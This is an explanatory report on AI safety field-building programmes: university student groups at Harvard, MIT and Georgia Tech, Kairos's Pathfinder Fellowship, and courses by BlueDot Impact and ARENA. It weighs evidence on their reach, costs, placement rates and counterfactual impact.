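# Student groups, courses and fellowships in AI safety: breadth and depth in developing talent

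## What the programmes are for and how they differ

Field-building is work that increases the number or ability of people working on AI safety. Funders also call it capacity-building. Its main training routes are student groups, courses, part-time research projects and fellowships.

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, uses "AI safety" to mean any work, technical or not, that reduces catastrophic risk from AI. Technical researchers study how to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend (alignment), what happens inside it when it produces an answer (interpretability), and which dangerous tasks it can do (evaluations). Other people draft regulation, advise governments, write for the public, or run the organizations where the researchers work.

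Some researchers object to what this definition excludes. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the AI ethics papers. A discriminatory hiring system therefore usually counts as an ethics problem rather than the kind of problem AI safety programmes mostly train people to work on.

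### The size of the field

AI safety workers have four main kinds of employer. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams, which are much smaller than the teams that make their models more capable. Governments employ others, for instance at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The rest work mainly for non-profits, such as Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR, or in a small number of university research groups.

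The newest count covering technical work, policy, governance and advocacy is from September 2025. Stephen McAleese found 70 technical organizations and 45 others through web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites to judge the number of full-time equivalents at each. He estimated that about 600 people were in technical work and 500 in the other three fields. 80,000 Hours uses his work for its own figure of "over a thousand". He had put the total at 400 in 2022, and 80,000 Hours gives a few dozen for 2017.

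The total could be wrong in either direction. McAleese's technical list includes the non-profit Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. He counted 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, though a member of the centre thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. He probably missed more people than he overcounted, because he included only organizations that present themselves as doing AI safety, not academics who work on the same questions elsewhere. Silva classed 6.4% of the 2025 conference papers as safety research, up from 0.5% in 2020. That is roughly 1,300 papers, more than the number of people McAleese counted, although many of their authors surely spend only part of their time on safety.

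Safety staff at the AI companies are especially hard to count. McAleese estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 85 technical safety researchers between them. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column from March 2026, reports that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai identified 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and its count included bug-bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts. Three of the companies still called the estimate too low, and none would supply a better one. It seems safe to say that somewhat over a thousand people worked full time on catastrophic risk from AI in late 2025. A looser definition might double that.

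### Why the field trains its own people

Much of the training began in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its university groups were discussing AI risk when few academics were, and many of today's researchers and programme founders came through them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an ethnography of the field in which Ahmed and colleagues describe a close-knit community with its own jargon, forums and prize competitions. They say it relies heavily on trust and reputation and runs some risk of intellectual monoculture. Silva is more critical, arguing that the movement's intellectual roots explain why it treats racial harm as a subject for others. The link to effective altruism has weakened since about 2023, and more newcomers now come to AI safety directly.

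Universities train some of these people, but a doctorate needs a supervisor who works on the subject, and fewer than twenty of the 70 entries on McAleese's technical list are university groups. A doctorate also takes years, a serious drawback for anyone who expects very powerful AI soon. Most employers in the field are outside academia, and no degree prepares a person to run a research fellowship or brief a minister on model evaluations.

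The field's own programmes also admit people whom a doctoral programme or a company's research team would probably turn away. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a list on a personal website of programmes open to outsiders, notes that most of them require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. But these programmes award no degree that employers already know how to interpret, so when participants later apply for jobs, a great deal depends on what they have produced and who will vouch for them.

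### From a reading group to a job

Ines, an invented student, is in her second year of computer science. In October she joins a reading group at her university's AI safety student group, a student-run club that introduces members to the subject and helps them start working in it. The person who runs the group, called an organizer, is a year older than she is. The reading group discusses a short paper over dinner each week. By December Ines is interested and knows six other people who take the problem seriously, but she cannot yet do anything useful about it.

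In the spring she takes an online course with set readings and a weekly facilitated discussion. It teaches her what the main research approaches are, where their proponents disagree, and which organizations work on what. A student with stronger programming skills might take a full-time bootcamp at this point and learn to train small models and study their internals.

Next, she joins a part-time research project. For ten hours a week, she and two other students test whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reaches its answers. An experienced researcher supervises the project as their mentor and talks to them every week. The experiment partly works, and they publish a write-up. Ines now has the start of a research record that people who don't know her can read and judge.

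She then applies for fellowships, which are fixed-term programmes, usually selective and often paid, in which participants do supervised work. Timing matters more than she expected. According to cleverhack, programmes recruit once or twice a year and keep applications open only briefly, and by October 2026 many of the coming winter's cohorts had already closed. Two programmes reject her, one of them as a near-miss applicant, meaning that she scored just below the level needed for admission. A third accepts her for the summer.

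As a fellow, she works full time. A mentor advises her on the research, and a research manager on the programme's staff helps her plan and finish the project. She leaves with a paper and, perhaps more valuable, a reference. Her mentor has seen her drop a weak idea and narrow an overambitious one, so the mentor can tell an employer something about her research taste, meaning her ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and how to scope them. A non-profit hires her that autumn.

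People don't always move through these programmes in order. Some go straight to a fellowship, and others find that they prefer running programmes to doing research. Those in the second group are known as generalists, a term that covers people working in operations, programme management, field-building and leadership. There are far fewer programmes for generalists than for researchers.

Every programme Ines took part in can now count her in its placement rate, the share of former participants who go on to work in AI safety. This rate does not measure a programme's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Ines might have found the course without the reading group, and the fellowship might have admitted her without the course.

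### Breadth and depth

The programmes Ines passed through spend their money differently. A programme can aim for breadth, reaching many people with little support for each, or for depth, giving a few selected people intensive training and supervision. Four measures show where a programme stands: how many people it reaches, how many hours of expert attention each person gets, how much it spends per person, and what share of applicants it rejects. The main programmes compare roughly as follows.

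| Programme | People reached | Expert attention per person | Cost per person | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student groups | Many, across many campuses | Little; students lead most sessions | Low | Small |
| BlueDot Impact's courses | Thousands | Little; a facilitator leads each discussion | Low | Varies by course |
| ARENA and ML4Good bootcamps | Fewer | Full-time teaching, shared by a class | Moderate | Large |
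| AI Safety Camp and SPAR projects | Fewer than the open courses | Regular but part-time, usually shared by a team | Low to moderate | Depends on the project |
| MATS, Anthropic Fellows and Astra fellowships | Fewest | Close supervision for months | High | Very large |

These quantities often move together because expert hours are scarce and expensive, but they don't always. A remote project may give a student good supervision at little cost, particularly if the mentor volunteers. The share of applicants rejected also depends on how many people apply, so it reflects a programme's fame and stipend as well as its depth. 80,000 Hours reports that one round of a three-month policy fellowship at IAPS, an AI policy institute, drew thousands of applications.

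Either strategy could be better value. As a made-up example, suppose a course spends $500 on each of 1,000 students, and 1 in 100 enters the field because of it. That is ten extra people at $50,000 each. Suppose a fellowship spends the same $500,000 on ten fellows, and five enter the field because of it, at $100,000 each. The course looks twice as cost-effective, unless the fellows' work is worth more than twice as much or the course's ten recruits still need a fellowship before anyone will hire them. Real figures are hard to get, especially the number of people who entered the field because of a programme.

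### The multiplier argument

Both strategies rest on the same argument for funding recruitment. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety field-building (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), argues that a person can contribute far more by recruiting a friend than by spending the same time on direct work, meaning research or policy. If she takes a little time to bring an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of the friend's career, she nearly doubles her own lifetime contribution. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker there, thinks that many of the people whom research and policy organizations now hire would have more impact if they founded field-building organizations or joined them early.

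80,000 Hours applies the argument to BlueDot Impact, which has a staff of seven and, by this account, nearly 1,000 former students in full-time AI safety jobs. If the courses deserve credit for a tenth of each of those careers, the seven staff have added the equivalent of almost 100 people to the field. 80,000 Hours assumed a tenth to look cautious, and no one has measured the actual share. The figure of nearly 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's total of 1,100 for the entire field, unless the field has grown a great deal since his count or BlueDot's alumni define AI safety more loosely than he did.

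The argument depends first on programmes changing what people do. Coefficient Giving's main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organization that its capacity-building team funded. This result is hard to dismiss, but the funder was asking about its own grants, found some respondents through the organizations it was assessing, and did not survey people who tried a programme and then chose unrelated careers such as banking. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the sample may be skewed. The four programmes on Ines's route also cannot each take full credit for her career, because that would count one researcher four times.

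It also matters whether the friend is equally talented. 80,000 Hours holds that the best people in the field are considerably more productive than their colleagues. If so, a programme that finds one exceptional researcher may achieve more than one that finds ten ordinary ones. This favours depth, provided the organisers can tell in advance who is exceptional.

If training programmes multiply the field's impact, they multiply its harms as well as its benefits. Some critics, whose view 80,000 Hours reports but does not share, believe that AI safety has done mostly harm so far, for instance by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding its development. Anyone who agrees with them should want less recruitment, or recruitment for a narrower set of jobs. Even people who think the field does good have to allow for trainees who go on to make models more capable.

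Finally, newcomers need people to supervise them and organizations to employ them. According to 80,000 Hours, some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. A programme that supplies interest and basic knowledge may therefore add applicants without helping employers fill posts. Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that run training programmes, estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, and about 300 as fellows of other kinds. The technical organizations McAleese counted had been growing by about 21% a year, which on a base of 600 people means about 130 new posts a year. His count misses some employers, some fellows already have jobs, and others will complete two fellowships before they look for one. Even so, these corrections would not easily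 close the gap between 2,000 and 130, and the people who fill the new posts will also need supervision.

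## Student groups at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere, and the Pathfinder Fellowship

Dozens of campuses have reading groups like the one where Ines, the invented student, first learned about AI safety. Two of the best documented groups are the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) at Harvard and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). They have offices, share a seven-figure grant and can draw on doctoral students who already work on the subject. A second-year student who books a classroom and buys the pizza herself may not be able to do what works for them.

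### How the two groups began

A few Harvard students started the group in the spring of 2022 as the Harvard AI Safety Team. In *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, one of the founders gives much of the credit to an earlier semester of outreach about existential risk. Students had handed out copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, and run reading groups and weekly dinners. The founder then emailed everyone known to be interested in AI safety and followed up with each person. Nearly all joined, and after three months the group had more than 15 active members.

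The group met on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30, with dinner. Members didn't have to prepare; they spent about half of each meeting reading a paper in silence, then discussed it. The group admitted only people who were considering a career in alignment, and the founder advised other universities to be similarly selective, even if it left them with five members.

That autumn the organizers recruited much more widely and split the group in two, one for each university. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that more than 230 people applied for an introductory course. About 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly sections, and about 60 were still attending near the end of term. The organizers had meant to spend more of the term on research and machine-learning skills, but the applicants were better than they expected. Afterwards they thought they had neglected their existing members.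 More people dropped out at MIT than at Harvard. The organizers suspected this was because the MIT group started late, had no office and had fewer friends joining together, and perhaps because people at MIT disliked reading groups.

By March 2023 the group had 35 members from the two universities, according to The Harvard Crimson. AISST has since reported about 95 members, including students of law, business and government.

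### A semester

Both groups still begin with an introductory course, which now lasts eight weeks. They call it a fellowship, although it is a reading group with no research project or stipend. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes the autumn 2026 version. Applications closed on September 23, and meetings started the next week. Sections of about ten people meet with two facilitators in the group's office, and the group provides dinner. They discuss how quickly AI is advancing, the evidence that models can become misaligned, how this could cause harm, what researchers and governments are doing about it, and how to find work in the field.

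The MIT group requires no background. The Harvard group, AISST, expects participants in its technical course to know the basics of machine learning, and runs a separate policy course that MIT students can also take. According to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, over a hundred people have applied each semester and about half have got in. These figures may be out of date, since the page lists past rounds only up to autumn 2023.

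In 2022, the organizers extended a seven-week course with 90-minute meetings to ten weeks of two-hour meetings, so that participants could do all the reading in the room. They thought participants understood and discussed the material better this way. When a section that met early in the week got little out of a reading, the organizers replaced it before the later sections met. Sometimes they gave sections different readings and compared the results. Most facilitators were doctoral students, and all but one had done research on the topic they were teaching, a level of experience few other campuses could match.

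People who finish the course can apply for membership. MIT's application takes about an hour and includes a technical part. Members get a key to the office, computing resources, weekly research discussions and small meetings with visiting researchers. The two groups take students on a weekend retreat with professionals once a semester. CAIAC, the Columbia University group, joined the April 2025 retreat and heard talks by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research. Between terms, MIT's group helps run a bootcamp that teaches students to replicate machine-learning papers.

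Research projects have been harder to organize. In autumn 2022 the groups matched 20 students with mentors, but the programme began only in late October and most students did little research that term. One organizer guessed that six to ten projects were under way, each with one to three students, and that almost none of the students had done research before. The organizer expected them mostly to learn skills, and warned applicants that some projects probably wouldn't help with alignment at all. When a new group at the University of Southern California asked whether to start something similar without experienced mentors, the organizer advised against it because students get frustrated by badly supervised projects and may lose interest in the subject, whereas a group can teach machine learning well with much less help.

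### Budgets and unpaid work

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has provided most of the money for both groups through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a local non-profit. According to Open Philanthropy, an early grant of $151,678 paid for the lease on an office for the Harvard group. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $550,000 for education and outreach to Harvard students, according to *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, a grant page from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money. Good Ventures also lists $1,170,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended in October 2024 for both groups' operating costs.

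If this last grant covered one year and the two groups had 200 members between them (both guesses), it came to almost $6,000 a member. That is a lot for a student club, and these two groups are not a good guide to what the others cost.

In autumn 2022, more than a dozen organizers at Harvard and MIT each spent over ten hours a week on the groups, and several worked on them almost full time. That comes to at least 120 hours a week, or nearly one hour for each person who had enrolled in the introductory course. At Georgia Tech, the organizers are volunteers who fit the work around their degrees.

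### Known careers of members

MIT AI Alignment lists OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Redwood Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the places where its members and alumni have worked. The Harvard group's list is similar. Neither group has published how many people its list covers or what its other members went on to do.

Individual stories show more of how a group can help its members. Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024) describes Gabriel Wu, then a Harvard undergraduate, telling fellow member Naomi Bashkansky that he couldn't see himself leaving the path he was on. Wu later became the group's director and now works on alignment at OpenAI. He told Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving that older students kept pushing him to apply for things and seemed to believe in him. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, made most of his close friends through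 the group. He thinks he probably owes his job to a talk with Redwood's chief executive in a hot tub at one of the retreats. Bergal acknowledges that she picked these stories partly because they were good ones, but both men describe something specific the group did for them.

The research record is weaker evidence. AISST (2024) lists more than 24 papers and policy works that its members released in one summer. Samuel Marks and Claudio Mayrink Verdun, who already had doctorates, were authors on nine of them, and three of Mayrink Verdun's papers are about medical scans. Undergraduates were lead authors on other works, and a student due to graduate in 2026 was the sole author of a report on licensing large AI projects. A group in Harvard Square will attract people who would have published anyway, and the list doesn't distinguish them from students the group taught.

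### Georgia Tech, and a national group in South Africa

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative has published the fullest figures of any group discussed here. In the 2025–26 academic year it received 359 applications for its technical and policy courses and accepted about 169. Around half of the technical participants were still attending at the end, compared with 85% of those in policy. Harvard and MIT saw the same difference in 2022, when 14 of the 15 people in their governance course stayed. This may be because policy courses attract people who already know what they want.

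More than 15 members went on to paid fellowships or full-time jobs that year, which the organizers call an outlier. Some of them had joined in earlier years or were organizers themselves, so dividing 15 by 169 would not give a proper placement rate. Places on fellowships such as MATS also count as successes here, though they are another stage of training.

National groups tend to serve people who have left university or live far from any campus group. AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town for ten people, with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. It accepted about one applicant in 100, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. A student group may accept half its applicants or more, give them eight dinners and hope that a few will stay. The South African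 group gave its ten fellows months of supervision, in a country with few other ways into the field. National groups elsewhere run online courses, share offices and act as the legal employer for researchers who have a grant but no institution.

### The 2022 dispute over what a group should be

When the Harvard group started, most students who discussed AI risk did so in a general effective altruism group. Universities had more than 80 such groups, but *AI Safety University Groups*, a 2022 post, counts only 16 groups with a substantial AI safety programme. An update that November put the number at about 30. The post argues that most students had never heard of AI safety, even among those interested in AI.

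The Harvard founders wanted a separate group so that it could have one clear purpose, use a different pitch, and welcome people with no interest in effective altruism. They presented alignment as an interesting technical problem that also happened to matter. *Why EA Community Building*, by a member of the Centre for Effective Altruism's groups team, accepts much of this and concedes that talking about AI safety is the most direct way to get people into it. The author still thought that general effective altruism groups were the right project for many organizers, and that the two kinds of group could share data and lessons.

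One student organizer made the more radical objection that AI safety didn't suit clubs of any kind, because a community can't last if fewer than one member in 100 will ever get a job in the field. Anthropic and Redwood Research had recently drawn about 100 applicants for every research post, most of them underqualified. On this view, organizers should give up their clubs and instead recruit students for a central online course, followed by workshops shared among universities. Others replied that the job advertisements were so vague that they invited hopeless applications. They added that ordinary AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are hard to get, and that students are more likely to attend something local and in person.

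A related proposal was to keep the clubs but replace discussion with technical work. It came from someone who had done the marketing for Columbia's effective altruism group, whose posters invited people to come and talk about AI. Few of the people who applied were strong machine-learning students. He thought the clubs should copy ML @ Berkeley, where about 50 students each spend 15 hours a week on courses and projects. It pays nobody and turns away 93% of applicants. Ambitious students join because they learn a skill, might publish a paper and get to work with other ambitious students.

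Organizers at Oxford, who already ran projects, worried that a club that offered projects first could end up training people to make AI more capable, because plenty of machine-learning students want research experience and don't much care what it is for. They therefore required students to take the reading course before starting a project. The proposal's author thought a technical training course could filter students in the same way, particularly if the club talked about risk at its dinners.

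Later experience favours separate groups but gives less support to the plan for projects. Organizers at Georgia Tech mentored six projects themselves and expect two to produce something publishable, both well behind schedule. They also put about 40 people into small groups that worked through a demanding technical curriculum, with help on request, and only two of those people are still involved. They concluded that such a curriculum needs close contact. The year before, as they describe in *Lessons from a Year of University AI Safety Field Building*, they had not found a single professor actively interested in AI safety. A University of Chicago organizer reported better results with experienced students as research managers and outside researchers who were asked for a little of their time. Projects probably attract stronger students, but they require supervision that most campuses lack.

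The groups also disagree about what to teach in the introductory course. Participants at Harvard and MIT liked the technical material on interpretability best, and the organizers regretted leaving it until weeks seven and eight, when many people had dropped out. Georgia Tech's group is now moving away from technical detail towards strategy and the reasons for worrying about AI. Harvard had doctoral students to explain the papers, which may account for the difference.

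### Pressure, shallow understanding and dependence on organizers

A student group can put pressure on its members without anyone intending to. It gives a first-year student dinner, friends, a place to work and introductions to impressive people, and the people in this circle tend to agree about AI. A student who doubts the argument may lose their social life. The stakes are also rising. The organizer at Chicago says three students there have dropped out to work on AI safety. Georgia Tech's organizers advise others to raise the ambitions of promising members, and say that this is often self-fulfilling.

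Organizers can reply that they admit people with different motives and don't present the work as a duty. Regular one-on-one conversations, which Georgia Tech recommends above almost everything else, also let members voice doubts in private. This is a reasonable answer when the organizer is willing to hear that a member would be happier in another career. But the organizer is usually a student too, and groups measure their success by how many members enter the field.

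Members may also come away with a shallow understanding. Eight meetings are enough to learn the vocabulary and the main arguments, but hardly enough to judge them. At Georgia Tech, many participants stopped doing the readings. The organizers respond by moving the reading back into the meetings, as Harvard did in 2022, and by treating the course as a way to find people who will go further. Their figures from 2024–25 fit that purpose. Over 90% of organizers and engaged members had taken the course, though fewer than 20% of participants became engaged members and the rest left with only what they had learned in a few evenings.

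The hardest problem to fix is that a group often depends on one or two people. The three success stories Georgia Tech gives from its one-on-one conversations all involve the same student, Yixiong Hao. One of the people he brought in became an organizer, won a place on the Astra Fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR. That was an excellent result for the field, but the group lost an organizer. Undergraduates leave within a few years in any case.

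New groups depend even more on individuals. Chin and Rodskog explain in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (2026) that a group starts only when a student already knows about AI safety, knows where to find support and is willing to become "the AI safety person" on campus. By their count, only 37 of the top 100 US universities have a group. They are looking for founders at the others and offer to help with websites, plans and the search for a co-founder. For a few promising groups, they may also do some of the organizing. Georgia Tech pairs each new organizer with an experienced one and gives applicants a two-week trial. These measures make it easier to replace a departing leader, provided someone is willing to take over.

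### What the 2023 survey found

Chin and Rodskog, like many supporters of student groups, cite the 2023 Coefficient Giving survey that also supports the multiplier argument. University groups were the most common influence on respondents' careers. The respondents included staff at AI companies and at research, policy and field-building organizations, and some promising people early in their careers. They listed their four main influences without prompts. A university group appeared on 82 of the 329 lists (25%), ahead of 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%).

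The figure is weak evidence about groups like AISST. Most of the influences dated from 2020 to 2022, when hardly any dedicated AI safety groups existed, so the groups people had in mind must mostly have been effective altruism groups. The result therefore supports the case in *Why EA Community Building* at least as well as it supports the case for AI safety groups.

People already in the field are also likely to overstate the effect of student groups. The survey left out those who tried a group and chose another career. Those who stayed may remember the group vividly because they made friends there, even if a book or a flatmate would have led them to the same job. Early-career respondents were still at university or had left recently, so a group would come easily to mind. Some might already have been determined to work on AI and joined a group for company.

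It may also understate the effect. Many respondents studied where there was no group, so they could not have listed one. If, hypothetically, only half of respondents had a group available, half of those who did named it. Respondents could also list only four items. Someone whose group sent her to a workshop, where she met her future employer, might name the workshop and the employer but not the group. An older student's influence can also spread through friends who never attended a meeting.

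It is unclear which errors are larger. The survey makes it hard to believe that university groups had no effect, since people rarely list something among the four main influences on their career for no reason. But a funder can't use it to estimate how many researchers another group would produce.

### Pathfinder

Until 2025, Open Philanthropy funded many of these groups directly through a fellowship for university organizers. It then closed the fellowship and passed the work to Kairos, a non-profit founded in mid-2024, explaining that organizers had benefited from more active support than it could give. Kairos already had a short mentoring programme, which had served organizers at over 35 universities. In July 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced that a single programme would now provide both funding and advice.

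Pathfinder pairs each organizer it accepts with a more experienced one for a semester of regular calls. Kairos gives the group $500 to start with. The organizer then draws up a budget with the mentor's help, and Kairos funds the group based on that budget. Groups that aren't legal entities receive a payment card with a spending limit, so students no longer receive grant money in their personal bank accounts. The money pays for things like meals, rooms and speakers. Some graduate students can receive a stipend, but undergraduates cannot. Experienced organizers who only want funding can apply for it at any time of year.

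Participants speak well of the fellowship. One organizer at a Brazilian university told Pathfinder that his group probably wouldn't exist without it. Kairos chose to publish that remark, but the claim is plausible where nobody nearby has run such a group before.

Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100. Part of this growth is probably a transfer, because organizers who used to apply to Open Philanthropy for money now have to apply to Kairos. The number of groups must have risen by less than Pathfinder's growth suggests.

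Coefficient Giving has given Kairos $50 million for two years. The annual amount, $25 million, is about a sixth of what Coefficient's capacity-building team gave away in 2025. The grant covers all of Kairos's work, including the research programme SPAR and the Generator Residency for generalists. For student groups, Kairos plans to pay regional organizers who each support several groups, start groups at more leading universities and let organizers spend time with groups elsewhere. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and expects 18 by the end of the year. If regional organizers stay in their jobs for several years, they could do more about student turnover than another round of mentoring calls would.

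Kairos has also counted about 80 people who took full-time jobs in AI safety after one of its programmes. It had an AI agent search for past participants, then checked each result by hand and kept only those at organizations it considered committed to AI safety. It calls the figure conservative, and the search surely missed some people. Kairos had trained over 600 people by the autumn of 2025, so the 80 are at most about 13% of all participants. The true share must be lower because several hundred more have joined since, though many of them are still at university and could not have taken a full-time job yet.

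Kairos believes that it caused a large part of these career changes, partly because many of the people had been in no other AI safety programme. This rules out another programme as the cause of those people's changes, but it doesn't show what they would have done if Kairos had rejected them. With so many programmes in the field, some would have joined another.

### How soon a student can contribute

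When Kairos began, its staff feared that students would be ready too late. They guessed that even their best participants would need one to three years before they contributed, and considered moving away from early-career training. Kairos now estimates 5 to 9 months for the most promising people, and attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency. Chin and Rodskog give a similar range for "top talent", 6 to 12 months from vague interest to a full-time job. Kairos funds their project, so their estimate is not independent.

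The claim covers a minority of participants, whom Kairos loosely describes as perhaps the top 10% in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder. Pathfinder's participants are organizers, most of whom know the field before they start, so their 5 to 9 months begin well after their first reading group. If Kairos also judges who is promising partly by how quickly they move, fast movers will be overrepresented almost by definition.

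Measuring recent participants can also understate how long it takes to find a job. If a programme starts in January and somebody checks the results in September, everyone who has found a job by then will have done so within eight months. Their average could be five months even if most of the cohort will need two years. Kairos may have allowed for this, but it has not given the number of people behind its estimate or the point from which it measures.

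As evidence that people are moving faster, Kairos cites participants who leave university for direct work, quit well-paid jobs to study full time, or campaign for political candidates who care about AI safety. Some of them are already contributing, but a person who has quit her job to learn machine learning has made a commitment without yet doing any safety research.

The Chicago organizer gives a very different estimate. The organizer expects a capable first-year student with no research experience to need at least three years to get a job at an organization that does good research, and thinks that a first project through the group saves about a year. The organizer admits to a bias, since they find very short timelines less likely than most organizers do. Both estimates could be right, because Kairos is describing its best participants, some of whom are nearly ready when they arrive, while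 the Chicago organizer is describing beginners.

The difference matters a great deal if powerful AI comes soon. Suppose it arrives in three years and only work done before then counts. Someone who needs seven months to start contributing has 29 months of useful work ahead, and someone who needs three years has none. If it arrives in ten years, they have 113 and 84 months, and the slower person is still well worth training. Short timelines are therefore a strong argument for backing organizers, graduate students and anyone else who is close to ready, but a much weaker one for teaching first-years.

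Kairos concludes that it should invest more in university groups, which has some merit even on short timelines. Nobody can reliably predict which students will progress quickly, and an open course is a cheap way to meet them. Partly because of timelines, Georgia Tech's group decided in 2025 to spend less time training new undergraduates and more on bringing together faculty and skilled students who could start on real problems. That seems the better use of a group's time if its organizers believe AI will be transformative within about three years.

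The argument from urgency is most dangerous when it persuades students to leave university. A student who drops out gains perhaps two useful years if timelines are short, but if they are long, she may spend decades without a degree that some employers and most governments still ask for. A group can encourage her to take a summer fellowship or a term's leave first, as Adam Kaufman did when he took time off from Harvard to work at Redwood. She can then find out whether anyone wants to hire her while she is still able to return to university.

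## Taught courses at BlueDot Impact, ARENA and ML4Good

The online course that Ines took can admit thousands of people a year, far more than research mentors could supervise. A course runs much the same way each time, so once someone has written the curriculum, a facilitator can lead a session if she knows the readings and can keep half a dozen people talking. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs free online courses, chooses its facilitators by watching them lead a mock discussion, and then trains them. A similar process would probably not work for choosing research mentors, because research projects go wrong in different ways and a mentor has to notice when an experiment won't answer the question it was meant to answer.

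Curricula go out of date, but revising one takes the same work for 30 students as for 3,000, and the student groups that borrow these curricula get the revisions for free. ARENA, a programming bootcamp in London, added a chapter on alignment science for its summer 2026 cohort, along with new material on interpretability, reinforcement learning and AI control (ways of using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm).

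A facilitator can correct a student's misreading of a paper, but after a few weeks of discussion she has little idea whether the student can do research. So, unlike a mentor, she can't give an employer the kind of reference that Ines got from her fellowship.

### How BlueDot grew

According to BlueDot Impact, a handful of people at Cambridge wanted to work on AI safety in 2021 but found no courses and few people to talk to, so they started reading groups. That summer, Cambridge's effective altruism group ran an online seminar programme on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It had 168 participants and 28 facilitators, one for every six participants. The team behind these AGI Safety Fundamentals courses, which had also run a course on alternative proteins, later founded BlueDot Impact to work only on courses.

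The second round, in 2022, used a curriculum by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, a fixed list of readings with a few open-ended discussion questions. Facilitators were so scarce that the organizers sent last-minute messages to people they knew. Two organizers spent two weeks judging applications, and one worked full time on logistics for three more months. BlueDot has since automated most of this and cut the logistics of a course to about a fifth of one person's time. It also recruits Teaching Fellows, who work at least half time and lead five to ten courses each. If each course is a group of six, as in 2021, one Teaching Fellow teaches 30 to 60 people.

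Most BlueDot Impact participants now start with a course called AGI Strategy and then choose technical AI safety, AI governance or biosecurity. Each course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. According to BlueDot Impact's job advertisement *Senior AI Governance Specialist*, a former participant, Luke Drago, cut the governance course from 12 weeks to five. BlueDot Impact says it has more than 10,000 alumni.

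In 2022 the organizers often didn't know who attended, so the number of people who finished that year's course is unknown. BlueDot now records attendance and breaks up groups when too few people come, so that the remaining members can join more active ones.

BlueDot has also decided that "training alone isn't enough". It runs in-person programmes for people who have already decided to work on AI safety. It also gives grants of up to $20,000 for a small project or event, and between $20,000 and $200,000 for someone who wants to leave a job and move into the field. The governance specialist in the advertisement was to spend 30% of the job placing graduates and another 30% designing the training.

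BlueDot Impact has the money to expand. Its *Work with us* page describes a staff of seven that had just raised $25 million and planned to grow to 20 and open in San Francisco in 2026. Jack & Jill's *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, a recruiter's advertisement, lists total funding of $35 million and a goal of growing from 3,000 to more than 10,000 participants a year. The person hired should be able to process over 100 applications a day, which leaves less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour day.

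### What happened to the 2022 participants

The best evidence about BlueDot's results concerns this early course. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows the 342 of 450 applicants who received an offer. Staff judged from application forms and CVs that 18 were already working on AI safety. After searching for each person online and surveying the alumni in January 2024, they concluded that 123 were working on it more or less full time. BlueDot reports this as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.

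Dividing by everyone who received an offer is strict, because it includes people who dropped out or never came. The definition of AI safety work was looser, as staff looked through LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. McAleese estimated that 400 people worked in the field in 2022, so a count of 123 from one course probably includes independent researchers and students whom he would have left out.

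BlueDot does not claim to have caused all of these careers. Of the 105 people who entered the field after the course began, 85 had already said on their application forms that they wanted to. BlueDot believes that it helped them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or made no plans, and BlueDot thinks most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. (Its conclusion drops the "most" and credits the course with all 20.)

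This estimate is better than most because people wrote their plans on the application forms before the course could influence them. But plans also change for other reasons. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by January 2024 many people had started thinking about AI risk for the first time. Some of the 20 would surely have been among them even without the course. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so its organizers can never know which of the participants' later steps it caused.

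If BlueDot is right about all 20, the course accounts for 16% of the 123 careers, so the tenth that 80,000 Hours assumed looks reasonable, at least for 2022. The course cost about £440 a student, or £150,000 for 342 people. That is £7,500 for each of the 20, and the same money also covered the help it gave the other 85. These figures are very good if they are even roughly right.

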